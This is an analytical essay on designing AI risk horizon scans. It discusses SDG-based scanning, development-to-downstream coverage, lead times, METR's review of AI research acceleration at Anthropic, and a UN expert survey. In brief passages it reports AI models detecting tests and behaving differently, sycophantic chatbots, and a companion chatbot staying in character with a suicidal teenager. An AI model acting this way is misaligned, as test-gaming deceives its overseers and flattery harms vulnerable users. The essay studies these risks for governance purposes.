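A trial is slower than a literature search, but it can show how large an effect is. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. For six weeks, students in their first year of senior secondary school practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students outside the programme. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

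The selection was random, so richer or keener students can't explain the difference, but the software may not be the only cause. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a blog post about the pilot, describes an after-school programme, and the bank's summary of the results, which Human Progress reposted, stresses teachers' support. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would have to give a second group the same hours and teachers, with ordinary exercises instead of Copilot.

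The trial also doesn't measure the official indicator, 4.1.1, which covers students only up to the end of lower secondary school. The trial's students were in senior secondary school, so the indicator wouldn't change even if every senior secondary student in Nigeria made the same gain.

Suppose, though, that younger pupils gained just as much in reading. If scores follow a bell curve and 40% of pupils reach the minimum level, a gain of 0.23 standard deviations would raise that share to about 49%, a big improvement for six weeks of lessons. But if the tutor teaches only one pupil in ten, the national figure would rise by just 0.9 percentage points. If two national tests each sampled 5,000 pupils at random, the measured change between them would have a margin of error of about two points, and real tests usually have a larger one because they sample whole schools. The official data could therefore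 fail to show the effect of a successful programme.

The increase also depends on how many pupils reach the minimum level to begin with. In a country where only 10% do, the same gain in learning would raise the proportion to about 15%, because fewer pupils are just below that level. Someone comparing the two countries might conclude that the tutor worked half as well in the lower-scoring one, even though its pupils had learned just as much.

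A sponsor scanning for effects on the SDGs therefore needs trials or careful comparisons of particular AI uses. Watching official indicators isn't enough, but they can guide what to test. *Impact Matters!* (2026) also works at the project level, proposing a method for auditing AI projects for their impact on sustainability and the public interest.

### Missed benefits and unequal access

The best argument for starting from the goals is that people can also lose out by not using AI. In its final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body called these losses "missed uses", meaning benefits that people don't get because they don't trust AI, lack the skills to use it or have ineffective institutions. If the Nigerian result carried over to a country with a million pupils, 40% of whom reach the minimum level, about 90,000 more children would reach it with the tutor than without. One pilot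 can't show that the result would carry over, but a scan for harms wouldn't detect such a loss at all, because a school without AI has no AI incidents to report.

Unequal access is a related risk, and a scanner who reads only the national figure would miss it. Suppose only the richer half of a country's pupils get the tutor. The proportion at the minimum level rises from 60% to 69% among those pupils and stays at 20% among the rest. The national figure improves from 40% to 44.5%, while the gap between rich and poor grows from 40 points to 49.

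This purpose also suits countries that build no frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Their governments have almost no influence over how an American or Chinese company tests its next model, but they do decide what their schools and clinics buy. Other forums have largely left these countries out. The UN AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. All UN member states have adopted the SDGs, and many already have officials who report on them and could use the findings.

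Such a scan could also correct an imbalance in the research. Vinuesa and colleagues searched the literature and found only a handful of cases of AI being applied to SDG problems in countries without strong AI research. A body that waits for published signals will therefore learn mostly about wealthy countries.

### Late data, a 2030 deadline and missing risks

Official SDG data arrive slowly. The OECD's *Mind the SDG data gaps* (2025) reports that in most of its member countries, more than 40% of SDG data points are over three years old. These are mostly wealthy countries with well-funded statistics offices. The United Nations' *Unlocking the power of data for sustainable development* (2024) reports that worldwide, about a third of SDG indicators had no data for the previous three years. In December 2026, a three-year-old figure describes 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

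The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) counts 139 targets with trend data, up from 135 two years earlier, and says its database now covers nearly every indicator. But the United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026) explains that agencies often adjust national data to make them comparable and estimate missing values. An estimate based on earlier years or neighbouring countries can't show what effect an AI tutor had last year.

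Even the reading indicator has lacked enough data. The World Education Blog (2024) reported that indicators under review needed data for at least 40% of countries and of the population in the regions concerned. The part of 4.1.1 that covers grades 2 and 3 fell short, and the UN moved it to a lower tier. The Global Coalition for Foundational Learning's *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* warned that it was at risk of being dropped unless coverage improved by 2025. The indicator was kept, but the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 4* (2026) still finds less coverage in the early grades and says richer countries are far more likely to take part regularly in comparable tests. So the data are scarcest in the countries that this kind of scan is best suited to serve.

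A scanner can partly avoid these delays by using leading indicators, such as how many schools have the tutor and how often pupils open it, but these don't show whether pupils learned to read.

The SDGs' deadline is 2030, but with a three-year lag, figures for that year arrive in 2033, when governments may be working towards other goals. The *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), from the UN-backed research network SDSN, says that formal UN talks on what follows the SDGs will begin in 2027. A sponsor who starts now should choose outcomes that any successor goals are likely to keep, such as child mortality or literacy, and avoid depending on the exact wording of a target.

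The most serious weakness is that some grave risks match no SDG target. Experts in the MIT study were especially worried about AI systems with dangerous capabilities, but no target concerns losing control of such a system. A catastrophe would show up under the target for reducing violent deaths, or in the health data, but too late for the scan to give warning. The scan can miss smaller risks too. The student's paper on bargaining agents might be included under target 2.c, on the proper functioning of food markets, but only if the agents were trading food.

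A scan based on the goals can also count a harmful system as a success. If cameras that track every pupil's face improved attendance and reading scores, a scan of SDG 4 would record only the improvement. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that an AI application could improve SDG outcomes without fully meeting ethical guidelines, and they describe the goals as a political compromise. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, Goh and Vinuesa (2021) support an eighteenth goal on digital technologies. It might cover some of what is missing, but diplomats would have to foresee the risks to write targets for them. A sponsor worried about catastrophic or unfamiliar risks should pay for a separate scan that starts from AI.

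### The UN DESA brief

The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) has published a short guide to AI foresight framed around the SDGs. *Leveraging strategic foresight to mitigate artificial intelligence (AI) risk in public sectors* (Maharjan, 2025) recommends that officials use horizon scanning to find new applications of AI in health, education and social protection, as well as emerging risks. It also recommends backcasting, or starting from a desired future and working back to the steps needed to reach it.

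Backcasting fits this purpose well. Suppose an education ministry wants 60% of pupils at the minimum reading level by 2030, up from 40%. Even if the AI tutor reached every pupil and worked as well as in Nigeria, it would add about nine percentage points. The other 11 would have to come from teachers, books, school meals or something else. By working back from the target, the ministry can see that a delay in buying the tutor matters, but a shortage of teachers may matter more.

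Maharjan's brief never traces a use of AI to a particular target or indicator, and its examples of governments using the methods come from general planning. Rwanda, for instance, used horizon scanning to study the future of its cities and countryside. The brief's main evidence on risk is a survey in which 348 people rated how concerned they were that various AI harms would get substantially worse within 18 months. The harms it presents include damage to the information people rely on, the use of AI in war, and discrimination. The UN AI Advisory Body and the UN technology envoy's office drew the respondents from their own networks, so the results don't represent experts in general.

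Like an ordinary risk scan, that survey starts from AI and looks for harm. Someone would still have to work out which targets each harm affects and by how much. An official can use the brief to choose methods but would have to choose the goals herself.

### A few goals or all 17

The UN has a political reason to cover every goal. Its *Note to the reader* states that all goals and targets are equally important, so a UN body that picked education over oceans would have to defend the choice to governments that care more about oceans. There is also a practical reason, since one AI system can affect several goals. An AI tutor that helps with SDG 4 (education) also uses electricity, which SDG 7 covers, and may widen the inequalities that SDG 10 is meant to reduce. A team that looks only at schools would miss the effects on energy and inequality.

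But assessing every target properly takes a long time. If one analyst needs two months to assess AI's effect on one target, all 169 would take 338 months of work, or almost three years for a team of ten. By then, the earliest assessments would describe AI systems that nobody uses any more. The team would probably go back to counting links, because no other method is fast enough.

Checking every indicator also produces false alarms. The United Nations lists 231 indicators. If AI affected none of them, analysts who tested each one at the usual 5% significance level would still expect about 12 apparent effects by chance. A team that chose five indicators in advance, explained why AI should affect them, and tested only those would expect one false alarm in every four exercises.

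It makes more sense to do a light scan of all 17 goals for signals and measure effects on only a few. A target deserves measurement if many people already use AI in that area or soon will, if researchers can find a fair comparison, and if a ministry could act on the results. Choosing only the targets with the best data would be a mistake. The OECD warns that official statistics already favour what is easiest to measure, and the poorest schools would be among the first left out.

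The UN AI Advisory Body made a similar proposal for quarterly research digests on areas where AI could help to achieve the SDGs, especially neglected ones. To serve as a scan of effects, the digests would need to cover harms as well as benefits. They would also need priorities, because a body that started in January 2027 and covered one goal per quarter would finish the seventeenth in early 2031, after the deadline for the goals. It could instead ask the governments that will use the results to nominate four or five targets, and begin with those.

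## Coverage: development, access, deployment or downstream effects

Once sponsors have chosen a purpose, they have to decide which stages the scan will cover. The London workshop listed four: development, access, deployment and downstream effects.

### What each stage shows

The Royal Society summary names these stages but doesn't define them. In ordinary usage, development means building an AI system, from choosing the training data to testing the finished model. Access concerns who could use the system and on what terms, including price, language and age limits. Deployment means using the system in a particular product or organisation, with specific users and safeguards. Downstream effects are the consequences for people, institutions, economies and the environment.

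| Stage | What scanners can observe | Who holds the data | How early it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training methods, computing power, results of internal tests | Mostly the AI companies | Often months before the public can use the system |
| Access | Prices, age limits, languages, internet coverage, models that companies withhold | Companies, app stores and telecoms regulators, with much of it public | Around the time of release |
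| Deployment | Who uses the system and for what, which safeguards it has, near misses | The companies that run it and the schools, hospitals and firms that use it | Before most of the harm, if somebody checks the records |
| Downstream effects | Injuries, jobs, wages, learning, lawsuits, pollution | Statistics offices, hospitals, courts and researchers | After harm has begun |

Data become easier to get but harder to combine at each stage from development to downstream effects, because a few companies hold most of the information about development, while information about effects is spread across thousands of institutions.

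### The UN panel's chain

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) uses a slightly different sequence to describe how AI affects an economy: technology, access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Technology determines what is possible, and access determines who could use it. Adoption happens when organisations build AI into their work, which takes money, skills, data and new routines. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI across firms, industries and countries, which shapes economic outcomes such as productivity and jobs.

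What the workshop called deployment roughly covers both adoption and diffusion, which are useful to separate. A wholesaler that tries a buying agent has adopted it, but the student's finding about high prices would matter only once rival firms also used such agents. Wide effects can come long after first use. The UN panel notes that clear productivity gains appeared decades after electricity reached factories, because owners had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

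The chain ends with economic outcomes, so it leaves out harms such as a child's death or a disrupted election, although the panel discusses both elsewhere. It also starts with the technology and has no step for the decisions of the people who build it. The workshop's four stages are a better frame for a risk scan, with deployment divided into first use and spread.

In practice, the stages in both sequences overlap. According to the panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, so deployment inside those companies is now part of development. Downstream effects can also begin during development, since data centres use electricity and water while companies train models.

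### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and some of their users are children. The UN panel describes testimony to the US Congress from a mother whose 14-year-old son became absorbed in a sexually explicit fantasy with such a chatbot. When he told it about his severe distress, it stayed in character and did not suggest professional help. He later died by suicide. Plaintiffs in recent lawsuits allege that such products contributed to other deaths and to self-harm, among adults as well as minors.

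Someone scanning development might be the first to notice the underlying problem of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. It can arise because companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A company's own tests could reveal this before release, but they wouldn't reveal that 13-year-olds will talk to the product at two in the morning. A chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to flatter a lonely teenager, so someone scanning development only for dangerous abilities would probably overlook the product altogether.

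A scan of access would show that the app is free, works on any phone and accepts whatever birth date a user types in. Much of the debate about regulation in richer countries concerns access, especially compulsory age checks. People who scanned only for access could tell how many children might use the chatbot, but not what it would say to them. They might also count a ban on minors as a success, although the panel points out that banning minors from all generative AI would cut them off from useful educational and health applications and would not protect vulnerable adults.

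At the deployment stage, the important facts are design decisions, such as how firmly the chatbot should stay in character, whether it should remind users that it isn't human, and what it should do when a user mentions suicide. The company's logs record how long children talk to the chatbot and how often they raise such subjects, but not whether a child has stopped sleeping or seeing friends. When a child stops using the app, the company can't tell from its logs whether she has made friends or is in hospital.

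User surveys can mislead in the same way. Chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as contact with people does, so a survey after one week might record a benefit. Dependence would take longer to appear and would show up in families and schools.

A scan limited to downstream effects would detect the most serious harm, but possibly not for years. Suppose 500,000 minors in one country use companion chatbots, and 2%, or 10,000, mention suicidal thoughts to one during a year. The panel reports that studies of chatbots used for mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. If that rate applied here, and each child had one such conversation, 900 children would receive a harmful reply. If one in 30 of those replies led to hospital treatment, there would be 30 extra admissions.

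If the country's hospitals treat 20,000 minors a year for self-harm, thirty more would be an increase of 0.15%, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. The company's logs would contain all 900 harmful replies. In this example, the deployment data give a far clearer warning than the official statistics, but a public body would have to persuade or compel the company to share its logs.

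### What outsiders can see of development

Scanning development gives the earliest warning, but outsiders can see very little of it. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Even results that companies report honestly can be misleading, because some models can detect a test and behave differently during it.

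The best recent example of what better access can achieve, and of its limits, is METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

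METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

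The result depends on how the analysts calculate it, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The public can't check that guess. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for it were among the material Anthropic removed. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

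According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

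Outsiders are already drawing large conclusions from the part they can see. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work far more, because progress also depends on computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, researchers would need to find improvements in methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computer experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speedup. The calculation is reasonable and its assumptions are simple, but a scanner outside Anthropic can't test them against the company's data.

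Anthropic's earlier report shows how much a public version can leave out. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading measure implied a factor of 1.97.

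That difference matters when a safety rule depends on a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who scanned only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

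The strongest models may also stay inside the companies that build them, so a scan of released products would detect development late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, a reading that the company's internal models rule out.

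METR's investigation covered one company that agreed to it, and Anthropic had the final say over which non-public information appeared. It is still much better evidence about development than anything a scanner could gather from product launches. A sponsor that wants to cover development should try to negotiate similar access, and should insist at least on the right METR had to disclose when a conclusion rests on evidence the public can't see. Without such access, scanners should say that they can barely observe development, so that readers don't take a lack of findings as evidence that there is no risk.

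### Harm depends on the setting

A scanner with perfect access to the laboratories could learn how capable a model is but still wouldn't know what happens when people use it. The UN panel describes a trial of two AI systems with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with a tutor designed to give hints and work step by step did 127% better. But when the researchers later tested what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutor's design reduced this harm.

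The language in which a system is used can matter as much as its design. In Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and a patient was told through machine translation that she had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. Tests in English would not reveal these errors.

The panel also argues that the same technology can affect jobs differently in different countries. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, and the panel takes the difference as evidence that institutions matter.

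Institutions may explain the difference between the American and Danish results, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. The American figure is for young workers in exposed occupations, while the panel elsewhere describes the Danish findings as macroeconomic effects. If such young workers made up 3% of a country's workforce, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.45%, which could easily go unnoticed in a national figure. To show that institutions caused the difference, researchers would need to compare workers of the same age, in the same occupations, over the same period. The two results do show that horizon scanners can't assume an employment effect found in one country applies in another.

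The workshop participants saw a particular need to monitor gradual harms that appear only when people interact with AI in society, such as effects on mental health and livelihoods. Researchers would need evidence from these people's lives even if they understood a model completely. Most of that evidence comes from rich countries, as does most research on the Sustainable Development Goals.

Scanners should therefore focus mainly on different stages for different risks. If a model could help almost anyone make a dangerous pathogen, the harm would depend little on where the model was used, and waiting for downstream evidence could be disastrous. Scanners should cover development for risks like this, even though they will have poor information about it. For tutoring, translation or hiring, where outcomes depend heavily on the setting, they will learn more from deployment and downstream effects.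 They can also work backwards from a harm such as a child's death, which might lead them to examine how a chatbot handled a crisis, and then the training that made it so agreeable.

### General-purpose AI, older harms and military uses

Coverage is also limited by the types of AI system included. The UN panel focuses its report on general-purpose AI but acknowledges that many systems perform only one kind of task. This focus is reasonable because over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and a fault in one widely used model can affect thousands of products. The panel also thinks single-task systems are easier to govern in high-stakes fields. In medicine, for example, AI for diagnosis can fit within existing regulation.

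But a scan with this focus would miss simple, lightly regulated systems that can do serious harm, such as the welfare office's scoring program. Including every program that sorts or predicts would make the scan unmanageable. A reasonable compromise is to include single-task systems when they help decide something important about a person, such as her benefits, medical treatment or whether the police stop her.

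Coverage is also hard to set because AI often makes older harms worse. The Royal Society summary gives online misinformation and cyberattacks as examples, and notes that a crash involving a self-driving car could fall under both AI and transport authorities. Scanners who exclude every harm that existed before AI will leave out fraud, blackmail and most discrimination, but if they include every harm in which somebody used AI, they will soon be counting ordinary crime.

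It is better to count only the harm AI adds. Suppose telephone fraud costs a country's bank customers €50 million a year, and the figure rises to €65 million after criminals start using cloned voices. The scanners should try to find out how much of the extra €15 million the cloned voices caused. They should not count the whole €65 million as AI harm, or ignore the increase because fraud existed before AI.

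A familiar activity can deserve attention if its scale changes enough. Programmers have always looked for security flaws in web browsers. The UN panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, then 423 in April 2026 after it began using advanced AI models. Attackers can use the same AI capability to find flaws and exploit them.

That ability also makes it hard to separate civilian from military AI. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software could help an army shut down an enemy's power station. The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI, and a sponsor might do the same because armed forces share little information. But a scan can leave out military operations and still cover civilian development of abilities that armies could use. The workshop participants warned that labelling topics "out of scope" can confine discussion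 to comfortable subjects. A sponsor that excludes military uses should therefore name another body that monitors them, or record that it couldn't find one.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

Scanners also need a way to organise what they find. The UN AI Advisory Body's 2024 final report proposed classifying risks by who or what is vulnerable, rather than by the technical features of AI. The main categories are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

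A technical classification of companion chatbot risks might have one entry for sycophancy. A classification by vulnerability would prompt separate questions about a lonely 14-year-old, an adult with paranoid thoughts and someone using a badly translated version. Each might need a different safeguard, since an age check could protect the teenager but not the adult.

Starting from the people at risk also makes borderline cases easier to handle. Scanners are less likely to discard a case because the technology is too simple or the harm too familiar. A family that loses its benefits is equally vulnerable whether the welfare office used a chatbot or a simple scoring program, and a fraud victim has still lost her money even if the crime is older than AI.

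Classifying risks by who is harmed works less well when a risk threatens nearly everyone. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, sorting the victims into groups would add little, and scanners would learn more by asking what the system could do. People may also discover who is vulnerable only after the harm occurs. Few parents, for example, would have listed imaginative teenagers with phones as a group at risk. So it makes sense to record both the people exposed to a risk and, where known, its technical cause.

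### The people missing from the definition

A list of possible victims doesn't identify who made the decisions that put them at risk. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's definition of AI hides these decision-makers. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and adds that modern systems learn from experience in the form of data. The definition doesn't mention anyone who designs the systems or sets their objectives.

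Earlier official definitions of AI gave people a larger role. In 2019, the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that somebody designs the system, but the UN panel left it out again. Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere" and fears that governments without their own AI researchers will copy the panel's definition into policy.

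The criticism of the definition is accurate, and it also applies to some of the panel's other wording. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, as if the chatbots had chosen to, when companies trained them and decided to release them.

But Salvaggio goes too far in claiming that the report effectively leaves out the people responsible for harm. The UN panel states that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", a line Salvaggio quotes with approval. The panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It calls for legal incentives to make companies build safer systems. Salvaggio's criticism is stronger on the workers who label training data, whom the panel barely mentions beyond listing data annotation as part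 of a supply chain that needs more study.

Salvaggio also treats deceptive behaviour by AI models as something their developers engineered. But developers can be responsible for releasing a model even if nobody asked for its behaviour. A scanner needs to record both the unexpected behaviour, which may be a new risk, and the decision to release the model, so that people know whom to ask about it.

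The same omission makes the panel's five-step chain a poor guide to development. The chain begins with technology, after somebody has already chosen the training data and objectives. An official won't know whom to question if a scanner reports only that chatbots have become sycophantic, but can ask a company about its decisions if the scanner reports that it rewarded its model for pleasing users and then offered it to teenagers without a plan for emergencies.

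## Time horizon: how far ahead to look

People who work on AI risks often divide them into near-term and long-term ones, but they use both words for several things besides time. If a sponsor set the time horizon by picking one of the two, the scanners would have to guess what she meant.

### Near-term and long-term

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that other researchers had mixed together four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term". Some use the terms to separate the risks of today's AI from those of much more advanced systems. Others use them to say when AI will affect society. "Near-term" can also mean that people already understand an issue well, and "long-term" that the harm could be extreme, up to human extinction.

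One guide they cite defines near-term issues by date, as those society is already grappling with, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. A simple scoring program that causes harm 20 years from now would fit neither definition.

Simple technology can have effects many years later. Suppose the welfare office's program wrongly cuts off a family's benefits in 2027, and the daughter leaves school early to earn money. She may still be earning less because of it in 2045. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such long-term effects of current systems, including lasting inequality and gradual changes in what people expect to keep private.

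Advanced capabilities can also arrive soon. The number of security bugs Mozilla fixed each month rose more than tenfold between 2025 and April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models. A team that classed such capabilities as "long-term" at the end of 2025 would have left them out of an 18-month scan, but Mozilla was using them within four months.

Confusing the meanings can also obscure what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two disagreed more about whether working on the problem now was important and feasible.

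A sponsor who tells her team to ignore long-term risks might want to exclude distant dates, thin evidence or talk of extinction. She should set the time horizon as a date, write separate tests for evidence and severity, and say what has to happen before that date for a risk to be in scope. For a slow harm, it makes sense to use the last chance to prevent it. In the welfare case that is 2027, when the family loses its benefits, though most of the lost earnings come later.

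### The lead-time rule

To choose the date, a sponsor can start from the person who will use the scan and ask how long she needs. Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment when a response to it takes effect. If a scan looks H months ahead, it can warn of a harm at most H months before it begins. If the response takes L months, the scan can help to prevent a harm only if

H ≥ L

Suppose a legislator needs 6 months to assess a warning and 18 months to pass a law, and firms then have 12 months to comply, so L is 36 months. If she receives a scan in January 2027, the law takes full effect in January 2030. A scan that looks 18 months ahead ends in July 2028. Every harm in it would begin at least 18 months before the law took full effect, so even an accurate scan couldn't help her prevent them.

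The scan could still help the legislator limit the damage. Suppose bargaining agents start costing buyers €60 million a year in July 2028. If she acted on the scan, buyers would lose €90 million before the law took effect. If she waited until prices rose, the law would take effect in July 2031 and buyers would lose €180 million. A scan that looked 36 months ahead could give her time to prevent the loss entirely.

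The lead time depends on who has to respond. The figures here are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Who responds | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company | Finding a fault in a chatbot, then changing and testing a safeguard | 2 months |
| An education ministry | Reviewing an AI tutor, then negotiating a new contract | 12 months |
| A legislator | Assessment, legislation and compliance | 36 months |
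| Governments negotiating a treaty | Agreeing a text, ratifying it and setting up inspections | 8 years |

The time real laws take to apply varies just as much. The EU's new bans on AI tools that make intimate images took effect about 13 months after the Commission proposed the package that contained them. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but many of its high-risk obligations will apply only in 2027 and 2028.

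The people who run the yearly conservation scan reason similarly. Wintle and colleagues say that end users' needs and available resources limit many scoping choices, including how far ahead to look. *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010* explains that William Sutherland, who started the scan, wanted to find issues early enough for people to begin research and develop policies.

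*Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) describes a case that partly motivated Sutherland's horizon scanning. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, and the EU introduced similar measures. Conservationists hadn't discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. To influence the programme, they would have needed to raise the issue before the president announced it, so a scan limited to policies already in force would not have helped.

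The rule gives only a minimum. Scanners will often get dates wrong, so a harm that is three years away may look four years away. If errors of a year are common, a legislator with a 36-month lead time needs a scan that covers the next 48 months.

The rule can also set a horizon further ahead than anyone can usefully scan. If scanners can't find useful evidence about 2030, their answers will be guesses. The legislator then has to shorten her lead time, for example by passing a law now that lets officials add new uses to a list later.

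### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The UN also ran a scan that looked 18 months ahead. As part of a horizon-scanning exercise for its 2024 final report, the UN AI Advisory Body asked the UN technology envoy's office to run a survey called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The survey was open from 13 to 25 May 2024, so the period it covered ended in November 2025. The UN DESA brief later used the survey as its main evidence on risk.

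The office first invited experts from its own network and the advisory body's, including people who had joined the body's discussions of particular topics. It kept inviting others while the survey was open, especially from regions often left out of discussions of AI, and found them through regional networks and referrals from early respondents. In total, 348 people from 68 countries took part.

Half of them, 175, were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Another 67 came from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe. The split by residence is less even, with 57% living in the Western group. The spread is still much wider than in most AI surveys, although 63 people is a small number for Asia and the Pacific, which has more than half the world's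 population.

The experts rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Overall, 40% were very concerned and 31% concerned. They also rated 14 particular harms from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). These are the six that worried the most people and the two that worried the fewest.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all other regions |
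|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the information people rely on | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others outside government | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| States' use of AI to harm individuals, as in mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
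| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Respondents outside the Western group were more concerned about most of the harms. The largest gap was over wrong information from AI in critical fields, such as a mistaken diagnosis, where concern averaged 3.88 outside the group and 3.53 inside it. The gap over autonomous actions was almost as large.

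Combining all the other regions hides a bigger difference between Africa and Asia and the Pacific. African respondents averaged 4.26 for overall concern, the highest of any region, while those from Asia and the Pacific averaged 3.79, the lowest. The Western group averaged 3.93. Africans and Latin Americans were especially worried about states using AI in war, with averages of 4.45 and 4.43. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in overall concern between the highest and lowest regions in a random sample, but the office didn't draw one, so the gap may partly reflect whom its contacts knew.

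When the experts compared the next 18 months with the previous three, 74% expected technical change to accelerate and 89% expected faster adoption. None expected adoption to slow down. Yet unintended autonomous actions, which included loss of human control over AI agents, came 13th out of the 14 harms.

Twenty-eight months after the survey, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. An incident in the summer of 2026, described in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), prompted the brief. The experts may still have answered the survey question correctly, because the period it covered had ended more than six months before the incident. Someone who expected serious trouble with AI agents in 2026 or 2027 could reasonably have answered "slightly concerned" about the period to November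 2025.

A short window can therefore produce an accurate answer that misleads readers. The advisory body described the results as a snapshot of current perceptions, but used them in a report proposing new global institutions, which take years to set up. One of these was an international scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel published its first report in July 2026, eight months after the survey's window closed.

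The case can't show that a longer window would have moved autonomous actions up the list, because the same people might have rated the risk just as low over three or five years. Also, 42% is a substantial minority. The case was chosen with hindsight too, since nobody would discuss the low rating if the summer of 2026 had been quiet.

A longer window would not have helped every user either. A legislator who needed 36 months to bring a law into effect, and who started the day the survey closed, would have finished in May 2027, well after the incident. She would have needed a warning by the summer of 2023. An AI company that could change its safeguards in two months would have had plenty of time.

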